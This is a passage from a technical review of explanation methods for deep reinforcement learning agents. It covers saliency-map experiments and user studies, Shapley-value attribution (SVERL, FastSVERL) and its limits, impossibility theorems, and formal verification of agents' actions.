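*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to this criticism by comparing the total saliency on each object with measured behaviour. In one of its experiments, recolouring the bricks in Breakout ruined the play of the agents with high saliency on bricks.

Another experiment uses three versions of Pong. The first has a single ball, the second adds another ball that brings no reward, and the third adds another ball and rewards the agent for hitting it with its paddle. The agents with the unrewarded second ball had more saliency on the first ball, while those with the rewarded second ball had more on the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even when the balls swapped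 colours.

Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted most of this without a map. But when the second ball brought no reward, the agents' maps still showed some saliency on it, and the agents still sometimes went for it in the trials, which the rewards alone would not have suggested.

The same paper studies a simulated arm that has to press one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agents had more saliency on readings from their joints and muscles than on the camera image. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorized the positions, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres. The new agents had much more saliency on the buttons (a difference of 1.31 standard deviations, p = 0.009). This is consistent with memorization, but the new agents had also learned a harder task. Moving the buttons in front of the original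 agents would be a more direct test.

The paper acknowledges that totals for labelled objects can obscure relations such as distance and speed. For example, "the agent avoids nearby enemies" is a claim about distance, which a saliency map can't highlight because no particular pixels represent it.

### What people learn from the maps

The papers that introduced the blurring method and SARFA both reported that their maps helped people, in studies with 31 students and 40 chess players respectively. Larger studies with a separate group for each condition have found weaker effects.

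*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people with no training in AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose which of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack, saw what the agent did, and then saw their group's explanation. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split each Q-value into kinds of reward (such as damage to enemy forts), a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The maps came from a different method than the blurring method.

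The maps came from changes to game objects, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, so they avoided the unrealistic pictures that Atrey and colleagues criticise. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions on a scale where four basic facts about the agent earned 100 points. The effect sizes below, in standard deviations, follow from the published test statistics:

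| Comparison | Effect size | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps and bars, against neither | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps, against everyone who did not | 0.31 | 0.086 |

Seeing both explanations raised the score by about 23 points. The separate effect of the maps is uncertain because the data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

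Anderson and colleagues suggest that the maps had their own strength, because 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence for the bars is stronger, because all eight people who noticed that the agent was irrationally worried about harming its own side had seen them.

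Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's next move, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. For three of those decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. For two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing.

The longer report of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), attributes the poor results of the group that saw both maps and bars partly to overload. These participants could look at up to four times as many maps as the group that saw only maps, so the problem may have been the number of maps rather than the combination with bars. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described the maps as "like where the eyeballs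 of the AI fall", which encourages people to see a bright region as something the agent is watching.

People also find it hard to predict a model's output from saliency maps in simpler settings. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that the maps helped people learn which features an image classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

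Explaining an agent also requires choosing which moments of play to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recruited 133 people online to judge three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Some participants saw randomly chosen scenes, while others saw scenes where the agent's best action was much better than its second-best, with near-duplicates removed. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, made with the selective relevance propagation rule that Huber and André had helped to develop.

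Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, then judged which of two agents played better:

| Task | Random scenes | Random scenes with maps | Selected scenes | Selected scenes with maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking important objects (average score) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Picking the better agent (correct answers) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

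Selecting the scenes made more difference than adding maps. The largest effect of selection was a rank correlation of 0.58, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw selected scenes was much more likely to score higher than one from the other group. The maps had no significant benefit on either task. Their best result was the rise from 54% to 65%, with a rank correlation of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.062.

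With random scenes, the maps may even have done harm, since the score for picking objects fell by half. The published p-value of 0.965 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and a test for decline would give about 0.035. Because the test for decline was not planned in advance, its result justifies repeating the study but is not a firm finding.

The maps did somewhat better when participants described the strategies in their own words. Among people shown selected scenes, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (rank correlation 0.195, p = 0.088), mainly because more people with maps wrote that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. The researchers had decided beforehand that this answer was correct, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet establish how such an agent really reasons. If they based that judgement on similar maps, the higher score partly measures how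 well people read a map rather than understood the agent.

Participants' comments suggest why the maps helped so little. Most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good when its saliency was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. An accurate map could therefore lead someone to trust the worse agent, a kind of misreading that Huber and colleagues later raised in reply to the Amidar and Breakout experiments.

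Newer work has begun to test explanations in words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 29 people predict an agent's next action with and without explanations written by a language model. The study also tests whether invented details in an explanation make their predictions less accurate. A similar study of saliency maps could show some people accurate maps and others maps from a different agent. If both groups became equally confident and equally good at predicting the agent, the maps would be making people more confident without helping them understand it.

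## Shapley values as an attribution with guarantees, and their limits

All the maps in these experiments came from heuristic methods. Shapley values are the main alternative with proven properties. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote needs a simple majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it but no party can alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has only two seats.

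For an agent, the players are the $n$ features of a state, and the payoff is the characteristic function $u(C)$, the output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(C\cup\{i\}) - u(C)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $|C|$ is the number of features in $C$. The term in square brackets is the effect of revealing feature $i$ after those in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$.

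Shapley proved that, for a given characteristic function, only the Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and nullity together. But the theorem doesn't specify which characteristic function to use, so someone has to choose one by deciding what the agent would do without some of its inputs.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It can explain three things about an agent in a given state: its behaviour (the probability of an action), the outcome (the return it goes on to collect) and a prediction (an estimate of that return, by the agent or an observer). Each has its own characteristic function.

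For behaviour, the function is the average probability of action $a$ over the states that match the known features:

$$u_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a|S)\;\big|\;S_C = s_C\big]$$

The average weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The function for predictions is the same, with the estimated value $\hat V(S)$ in place of the probability. The function for outcomes is the expected return if the agent acts on partial information whenever it is in the state under study and follows its normal policy everywhere else. Any change in return then comes from what the agent could not observe in that state.

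Beechey and colleagues considered two other ways to represent a missing feature. Training a new agent on each subset of features would produce agents that solve different problems from the original. Replacing hidden features with a special marker would give the network an input it never learned to interpret, much like the blacked-out screens in the insertion tests.

Averaging over visited states needs no retraining and never gives the network an impossible state. Beechey and colleagues also prove that this average approximates the original policy with the lowest mean squared error of any policy that uses only the known features.

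### The car and the road signs

The self-driving car from the start of the report passes two junctions on its route. At the first, the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of ten miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign shows a left arrow and two miles, and the car turns left and arrives. It visits the two junctions equally often.

At the first junction, the car turns right. If neither the arrow nor the distance is known, the car could be at either junction, so the average probability of turning right is 0.5. Either feature alone identifies the first junction and raises the probability to 1. Revealing the arrow therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.5, even though hiding either feature alone does not change the probability.

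To explain outcomes and predictions, Beechey and colleagues give the car a reward of −1 for each turn and +10 for reaching its destination. At the first junction, both turns lead there by equally long routes. At the second, turning right takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

| Junction and quantity | Nothing known | One or both features known | Score for arrow | Score for distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
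| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First: outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First: prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: outcome | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second: prediction | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but makes no difference to the return. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, so its expected return would be the average of 9 and −1. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because its sign shows that the car still has a long way to go.

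These scores describe single states, and averaging them doesn't rank the features overall. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores and prediction scores each always average to zero over the states the agent visits. For example, the arrow's behaviour score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

### Nine zeros in Tic-Tac-Toe

The difference between outcome and prediction is clearest in Tic-Tac-Toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every state. In Beechey and colleagues' example, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose.

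For the outcome, the opponent's two squares get the highest scores, because an agent that could not observe them might fail to block. For the prediction, all nine squares correctly score zero, because predicting a draw doesn't require looking at the board.

Beechey and colleagues (2023) use this example to criticise earlier work that applied the SHAP software package to an agent's value function. The resulting scores explain the value function as a predictor and don't account for how an agent with less information would play differently. Someone who took the nine zeros as an explanation of the agent's move would conclude that the board did not matter.

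### From 16 features to 28,224

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating the characteristic function for all $2^n$ subsets of features, and each value of that function is an average over states. Beechey and colleagues reached what they call the feasible limit with Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid, which has 16 features, 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states. In the game they present, many squares helped locate the first mine, but only one clue located the second. That clue got the highest score for both behaviour and outcome.

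A standard Atari agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. The number of subsets has about 8,500 digits.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores. The first network learns the characteristic function. Each training step takes a state the agent has visited, replaces a random set of its features with a value that never occurs, and trains the network to output the agent's action probability for the original state. Several states may look the same once those features are hidden. The network's squared error is then smallest when it outputs the average of the agent's action probabilities in those states, which is the characteristic function.

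The second network outputs the Shapley values of all the features in a state at once. Its training uses the fact that Shapley values are the best solution to a weighted least-squares problem, in which the scores in each subset $C$ should come as close as possible to

$$\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i \approx u(C) - u(\varnothing)$$

A final correction divides any remaining difference from the required total equally among the features. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return for each combination of a state being explained and a set of known features.

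Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome characteristic functions and for the outcome Shapley values. This is a good result, but a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large for a score of 0.25. Errors also accumulated across the two networks, since the second was less accurate when trained on the first's estimates than on exact values. A variant that replaced the first network with single sampled states avoided this problem and halved the training time.

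They then trained the behaviour networks on larger versions of the game:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic function | Updates, Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

Training converged every time, and the amount of training needed hardly changed as the game grew. But Beechey and Şimşek could not check whether the scores were accurate, because the exact values are infeasible to compute. The second network's training error measures only how well it fits the first network's estimates. Convergence also meant only that the error had stopped falling, whatever its level. When they required the error to reach a fixed level, in a simpler grid world, the amount of training needed rose with the number of states.

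For the 36-feature game, they present one state in which the guesses that narrow down the code have high scores and the empty rows score about zero. They take the zeros as a sign that the method satisfies nullity. This is weak evidence because an empty row also shows how far the game has progressed. In a small Mastermind game that Beechey and colleagues solved exactly, the empty row for the first guess had large scores.

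### What a learned estimate keeps of the theorem

Beechey and Şimşek prove that their networks produce exact Shapley values if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the best possible solution. Ordinary training does not guarantee either condition, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to the scores a user receives.

The final correction can hide this error. Suppose the true scores are 0.25 for the arrow and 0.25 for the distance, but the network outputs 0.4 and 0. The correction adds 0.05 to each, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. The total is now right, so efficiency holds and checking the sum would not reveal the error. But the scores violate symmetry and nearly remove the distance from the explanation.

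A reasonable reply to this objection is that Shapley estimates, unlike the blurring method, have a defined target, so researchers can measure their error in small games and reduce it with more computation. However, nobody has shown how errors measured on 8 features carry over to 36, let alone to 28,224.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids the problem of size by using a neural network to compress the 28,224 values of an Atari state to 16 numbers and applying SHAP to those, which reduces the number of subsets to 65,536. But a high score for one of these numbers does not identify a place on the screen. Linking the number to the ghosts or the pellets requires a second explanation, of the compressing network, and the Shapley guarantees for the 16 numbers do not cover it.

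One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games. Its attribution scores were negligible, as expected, because an agent that always takes the same action shows no differences in behaviour to attribute.

### How to model a missing feature

SVERL uses a conditional average, which covers only states that match the known features. The usual alternative, which most SHAP software uses, is the marginal average. It keeps the known features and fills in the hidden ones from randomly chosen states, as if they were independent of the known ones.

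The choice can decide which features get credit. Take three cars that behave identically at the two junctions on the route but follow different rules. The table gives their scores for turning right at the first junction:

| Rule | Arrow, conditional | Distance, conditional | Arrow, marginal | Distance, marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the arrow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turn right at ten miles, left at two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
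| Turn right if either feature indicates it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional scores depend only on what the cars do in the states they visit, so all three cars get the same scores. The first car ignores the distance, but the distance still gets half the credit because it reveals which junction the car has reached. The nullity axiom does not prevent this because, with conditional averaging, it guarantees a score of zero to features that carry no information about the action, rather than to every feature the network ignores.

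Marginal averaging separates the cars, but only by giving them signs that do not exist on the route, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of two miles. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between conditional and marginal averaging a catch-22. Conditional averaging requires a separate model of how the features relate to each other, while marginal averaging depends on how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data. They describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this dependence with models that discriminated illegally on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

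Beechey and colleagues defend the conditional average by arguing that neural networks rarely ignore a feature entirely and that a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that the choice of average may depend on the user, who must understand the assumption behind it.

The second argument is less convincing when a state assumed to be impossible could occur. If a damaged sign showed a right arrow and a distance of two miles, the first car would turn right and the second would turn left. This difference cannot be predicted from the conditional scores. The marginal scores reflect it, but testing each car on the damaged sign would show it more directly.

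Conditional averaging also weakens the linearity guarantee. A car controlled by a mixture of two agents may visit different states than it would under either agent alone. This changes the conditional average, so the mixture's Shapley values need not be the average of the two agents' Shapley values. The linearity axiom applies to mixtures of characteristic functions, which match mixtures of agents only if the distribution of states stays the same.

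### Copies of a feature

Kumar and colleagues also show that the scores depend on which features someone lists. If a second arrow on the sign always repeats the first, any one of the three features identifies the junction, so each gets a third of 0.5, or 0.167. Together the arrows score 0.333, where the single arrow scored 0.25, and the distance's score falls from 0.25 to 0.167, even though the car behaves as before.

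This matters for images, where an object consists of many pixels that carry nearly the same information. If any single pixel of the road sign or of a nearby tree is enough to identify the junction, whichever object has more pixels gets more total credit.

One remedy is to score related features as a group. The whole sign would then score 0.5, however many arrows it had. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot model some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and it gives a positive result for group scores. However, a group score does not separate the contribution of the arrow from that of the distance.

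Frye and colleagues proposed another remedy, which uses causal knowledge. If the second arrow is known to copy the first, their method counts only the orders in which the original comes first, and the copy gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends on how much the analyst already knows about the features. This may be acceptable for an agent in a simulated game, because the analyst can get much of that knowledge from the program that draws the screen.

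### Dividing credit and finding causes

Shapley values measure contributions to an output, but people tend to infer more from them than that. Beechey and colleagues accept that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

In their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's horizontal and vertical coordinates and published an interpretation of the swapped numbers. They later corrected the mistake and wrote that the discussion had not been entirely incorrect, but had considered only some of the combinations behind each score. A plausible interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a user has understood the scores, since even the method's inventors found a sensible meaning in the wrong numbers.

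Their Minesweeper example shows a better practice. Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome scores, which suggested that observing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. They treated this as a hypothesis and calculated a second set of scores, for the probability of opening each square. These scores supported the hypothesis, but this still only checks one attribution against another, without an experiment on the agent.

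Kumar and colleagues question whether the axioms suit feature attribution. The uniqueness theorem needs linearity, and they cite game theorists who call that axiom "mathematically convenient". Their example is a model that multiplies independent readings, each with an average of zero. If there are two readings, 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each reading gets a score of 5. The equal split is defensible, because replacing either reading with its average reduces the output to zero. But it does not help someone decide which reading to adjust, since raising the first by 0.1 adds 1 to the output and raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.1.

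Two papers make the stronger claim that exact Shapley values can be misleading about which features matter. Both call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can score zero while irrelevant ones get nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions of any number of yes-or-no inputs.

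A small case shows where the two ideas part. Take the earlier agent that brakes for a red light or brake lights, and suppose each is on half the time, independently of the other. Now the red light is on and the brake lights are off. The red light guarantees braking, so the state of the brake lights is irrelevant by this definition. But its Shapley value is −0.125:

- With nothing known, the agent brakes with probability 0.75.
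- Learning first that the brake lights are off lowers this to 0.5, a change of −0.25.
- Learning it after the red light changes nothing, so the average is −0.125.

The negative score is reasonable as a measure of information, since unlit brake lights make braking less likely. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that the brake lights affected this particular decision. The two papers therefore show a conflict between definitions of importance more than a mathematical error. Relevance is the better definition for an operator who wants to know what made the agent brake.

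### What the impossibility theorems assume and prove

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) state the random-guessing result described earlier as a problem in which the user must choose, from the scores alone, between two hypotheses about how a model responds to one feature near its current value.

The main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency relative to a baseline, the set of reference inputs with which the method compares the current one. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem makes two assumptions:

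- The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the neighbourhood in question, and the baseline includes values in that range but outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either hypothesised behaviour inside the neighbourhood with any simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Specificity is the user's chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis. For any rule that uses only the scores,

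$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

The proof relies on the baseline. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the current output minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's output at feature values far from the current one shifts that average, and so the score, without changing the model's behaviour near the current value. Any score can therefore occur with any local behaviour.

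Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and the baseline distance is 60 metres. The car does not brake at either distance, so the distance reading scores zero. It would score zero whether the car brakes fully at 19 metres or never brakes at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, since the worst case may not be typical. For one very simple family of curves, they prove that the score's sign gives the wrong direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These results are a reason to doubt Shapley scores for this kind of question, but they don't show that gradient maps of a game screen are any better.

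The theorem does not strictly cover SVERL, because the proof for SHAP uses marginal averages. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averages but leave it to future work. The three cars show a similar ambiguity without the theorem, because their conditional scores are identical but two of them would turn in opposite directions at a damaged sign.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model directly can work where the scores fail. Suppose the output can change no faster than its input, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Testing $n$ random values in that range never gives a false positive and detects a real effect with probability $1-0.6^n$, or 92% for five tests. For ten features that can change together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 tests. The calculation requires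 a known limit on how fast the output can change. If that limit is ten times higher, the effect can occupy a range ten times narrower, and reaching 90% for one feature takes about 57 tests instead of five.

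## The argument that missing guarantees rule out safety-critical use

Direct tests like these need no attribution scores, which raises the question of how much a safety argument depends on explanations at all. Beechey and Şimşek repeat the two complaints about opaque agents and explanation methods without guarantees. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* links them: nobody has proved that heuristic explanations are correct, and this makes them harder to apply to critical systems, "where regulatory bars are high". Neither paper sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to need these four:

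1. Putting an agent in charge of a dangerous process requires justified claims about how it will behave in states nobody has tested.
2. An explanation supports such a claim only if its scores have a known relation to the agent's behaviour.
3. Heuristic maps have no such relation.
4. Heuristic maps therefore cannot serve as safety evidence.

### What testing leaves open

Suppose a driving agent completes 10,000 simulated trips without a crash. If the trips were independent, we can be 95% confident that it crashes on fewer than 0.03% of trips of the same kind. Over a million real trips, that still allows about 300 crashes. The bound also does not cover driving in snow if the simulator never produced any.

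Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe a further problem with agents in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An agent's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can add up. A policy may withstand small disturbances at every step and still break a safety requirement after a long run. They conclude that testing alone cannot rule out such failures, which supports the first premise.

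However, the premise concerns the agent, whereas safety depends on the whole system. Engineers can add a shield, a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. For example, if a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If the agent chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 metres before the next choice, so the shield should brake whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 42 metres away. The engineers need justified claims about the shield, the brakes and the distance sensor, but they don't have to predict the network's choices in untested states.

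The shield is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop and the shield would act far too late. Marzari and colleagues add that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states. If there is no formula for the safe states, engineers can train a second network to recognise them, but they then have to verify that network too.

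### Proving a property without explaining it

The second premise sets a condition for explanations, but a safety case may not contain any. Formal verification can establish a claim about untested states directly. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot with lidar, a laser distance sensor, has an obstacle straight ahead. The engineer gives a range for each sensor reading to allow for noise. A verifier then tries to find readings within those ranges that would make the robot drive forward, or to prove that none exist. Such a proof covers every state in the ranges without explaining the robot's choice.

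Many verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network scores turning above driving forward by a margin of $h_1 - h_2 + 0.05$, where both hidden units copy one sensor reading between 0.1 and 0.2. The margin is always 0.05, so the robot always turns. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately has to allow for $h_1 = 0.1$ and $h_2 = 0.2$, which gives a margin of −0.05, so it can't prove that the robot always turns. If it splits the range into four equal parts, the lowest margin it computes for each part is 0.025, and the proof succeeds. With ten sensor readings, splitting each range into four would produce $4^{10}$ cases, or about a million.

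This growth is the main obstacle. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all inputs that led to unsafe outputs in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of them, with an error of 0.06%. Their comparison used plain, fully connected networks. Verification is harder for agents with memory, and proofs about long runs need a model of how the environment responds.

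Agents that receive camera images pose a more basic difficulty. An engineer can describe "an obstacle straight ahead" as a range of lidar readings, but nobody can write down ranges of pixel values that cover every picture of a pedestrian. Verification is therefore weakest for the agents that people most often explain with saliency maps. A shield does not solve this problem if it has to recognise the pedestrian from the same images.

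Explanations can also come after the safety proof. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) builds on a tool that verifies policies and examines the inner workings of a trained policy in states that satisfy a chosen safety property. The proof already supports the safety claim, so the explanation is used to help people understand the policy.

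### Validation in place of a theorem

As worded, the third premise is false for the drop in Q-value, which directly measures the effect of removing an object. But heuristic maps lack a known relation to other changes and other states.

Experiments could in principle supply a guarantee. Many medical tests have no theorem behind them, but doctors rely on them because trials have measured how often they are wrong. A similar trial for saliency maps would need a precise claim, such as "removing any object with a score below 0.1 will not change the agent's action". Researchers would then sample states from the conditions in which the agent will work, remove low-scoring objects in the simulator, and count how often the action changes.

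To show with 95% confidence that the claim fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, researchers would need about 3,000 independent tests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. Successive frames are almost identical, so the tested states should come from separate episodes. The researchers would have to fix the method's settings beforehand and repeat the tests if they retrained the agent. They would also have to test dangerous states separately, because if one state in 1,000 is dangerous, 3,000 random tests would include only about three.

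Existing evidence falls well short of a guarantee. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers commonly remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse. The average drop in performance does not show how often the map is wrong, or whether it is wrong in states where an error would be dangerous. In the benchmarks on Atari agents, even the ranking of the explanation methods changed with the colour used to cover pixels.

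Such a trial would also make the maps partly redundant. Each test measures directly how the agent responds to a missing object, so the 3,000 results would be safety evidence even without the maps. A map adds something only where a direct test is impossible. For example, a car on the road can't remove the lorry ahead to test whether its agent would still brake, but a validated map could trigger an alarm if the lorry scored close to zero. As with ordinary testing, the measured error rate would apply only in conditions like those of the trial. The third premise is therefore a fair description of the evidence today, but better experiments could make it false.

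### Whether credit axioms do better

The second premise applies to Shapley values too. Their relation to the characteristic function is known, but that is not enough to predict how the agent will act in an untested state. Two of the cars in the previous section had identical Shapley values but would turn in opposite directions at a damaged sign.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* reports a more direct test. For runs by two navigation agents, the researchers computed the smallest set of sensor readings that provably forces the agent's actions. They then let LIME and SHAP each choose the same number of readings, and checked how often those also forced the actions:

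| Length of run | LIME, GridWorld | SHAP, GridWorld | LIME, TurtleBot | SHAP, TurtleBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 15% | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| 2 steps | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 steps | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

For runs of six steps or more, neither LIME nor SHAP ever chose a set that forced the actions. Although SHAP is based on the credit axioms, it did much worse than LIME on one agent and only slightly better on the other.

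The test is strict because a choice with no spare readings has to exactly match one of the smallest possible sets that determine the agent's action. Allowing a few more readings might have raised the scores considerably, and neither method was designed for this purpose. Even so, a user who assumed that SHAP's top readings were enough to determine the action would usually have been wrong.

### Features that provably force an action

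The sets in that comparison come with a proof of sufficiency. For a network $N$ that chooses action $a$ in a state $v$, a set of features $E$ is a sufficient explanation if fixing its values forces the action:

$$\forall x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow N(x) = a$$

A verifier can check whether an explanation $E$ is correct by searching for a state that agrees with $v$ on every feature in $E$ but leads to a different action. If no such state exists, the explanation is correct. The set of all features always passes, so the aim is to find a small set that passes.

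A simple procedure starts with all the features and tries to release them one at a time. Take the driving agent that brakes for a red light or brake lights, in a state where it sees both and a billboard:

1. Release the billboard. The agent brakes whatever the billboard shows, so the billboard is not needed.
2. Release the red light. The brake lights still force the agent to brake, so the red light is not needed either.
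3. Release the brake lights. Now nothing is fixed, and the verifier finds a state in which the agent does not brake. The brake lights have to stay.

The resulting explanation contains only the brake lights. If the procedure had tried to release the brake lights before the red light, the explanation would have contained only the red light. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several distinct explanations of this kind. A user who sees only the first explanation learns that the brake lights are enough to make the agent brake, but may wrongly conclude that the agent ignores red lights.

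*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* calls a set of features a contrastive example if changing them could alter the agent's action. If the agent brakes for either light, the two lights together form a contrastive example, because someone has to change both to stop it from braking. If it needs both lights to brake, each light is a contrastive example on its own. Every sufficient explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive example, so a program can find the smallest explanation by listing the minimal contrastive examples and then choosing the fewest features that include one from each.

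### Explaining a whole run

The same paper extends the definition to runs of several steps. An explanation then consists of a set of readings for each step, which together force the whole sequence of actions. The method also gives the verifier the possible transitions between states, which makes explanations smaller because one reading can determine others. If the target never moves, for example, fixing its position in the first step fixes it for the rest of the run.

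They tested the idea on two kinds of agent, both with small networks. The GridWorld agents move around a 10 by 10 grid and have eight inputs (their own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle sensors) and two hidden layers of 8 neurons each. The TurtleBot agents steer a wheeled robot and have nine inputs (seven lidar readings and the angle and distance to the target) and two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

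The obvious way to explain a run of eight steps is to chain eight copies of the network and verify them as one large network, but verification time can grow exponentially with the network's size. The researchers developed two faster methods. One works through the steps in order and keeps all later readings fixed, so each check needs only one copy of the network. It produces a minimal explanation, from which no reading can be dropped without breaking the guarantee, though a different set of readings might be smaller. The other finds contrastive examples for individual steps, checks whether earlier steps allow them to occur, and uses them to compute the smallest explanation.

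| Agent | Explanation | Method | Average time | Average size | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridWorld | Minimal | Chained copies | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| GridWorld | Minimal | Step by step | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| GridWorld | Smallest | Chained copies | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| GridWorld | Smallest | Contrastive examples | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |
| TurtleBot | Minimal | Chained copies | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
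| TurtleBot | Minimal | Step by step | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
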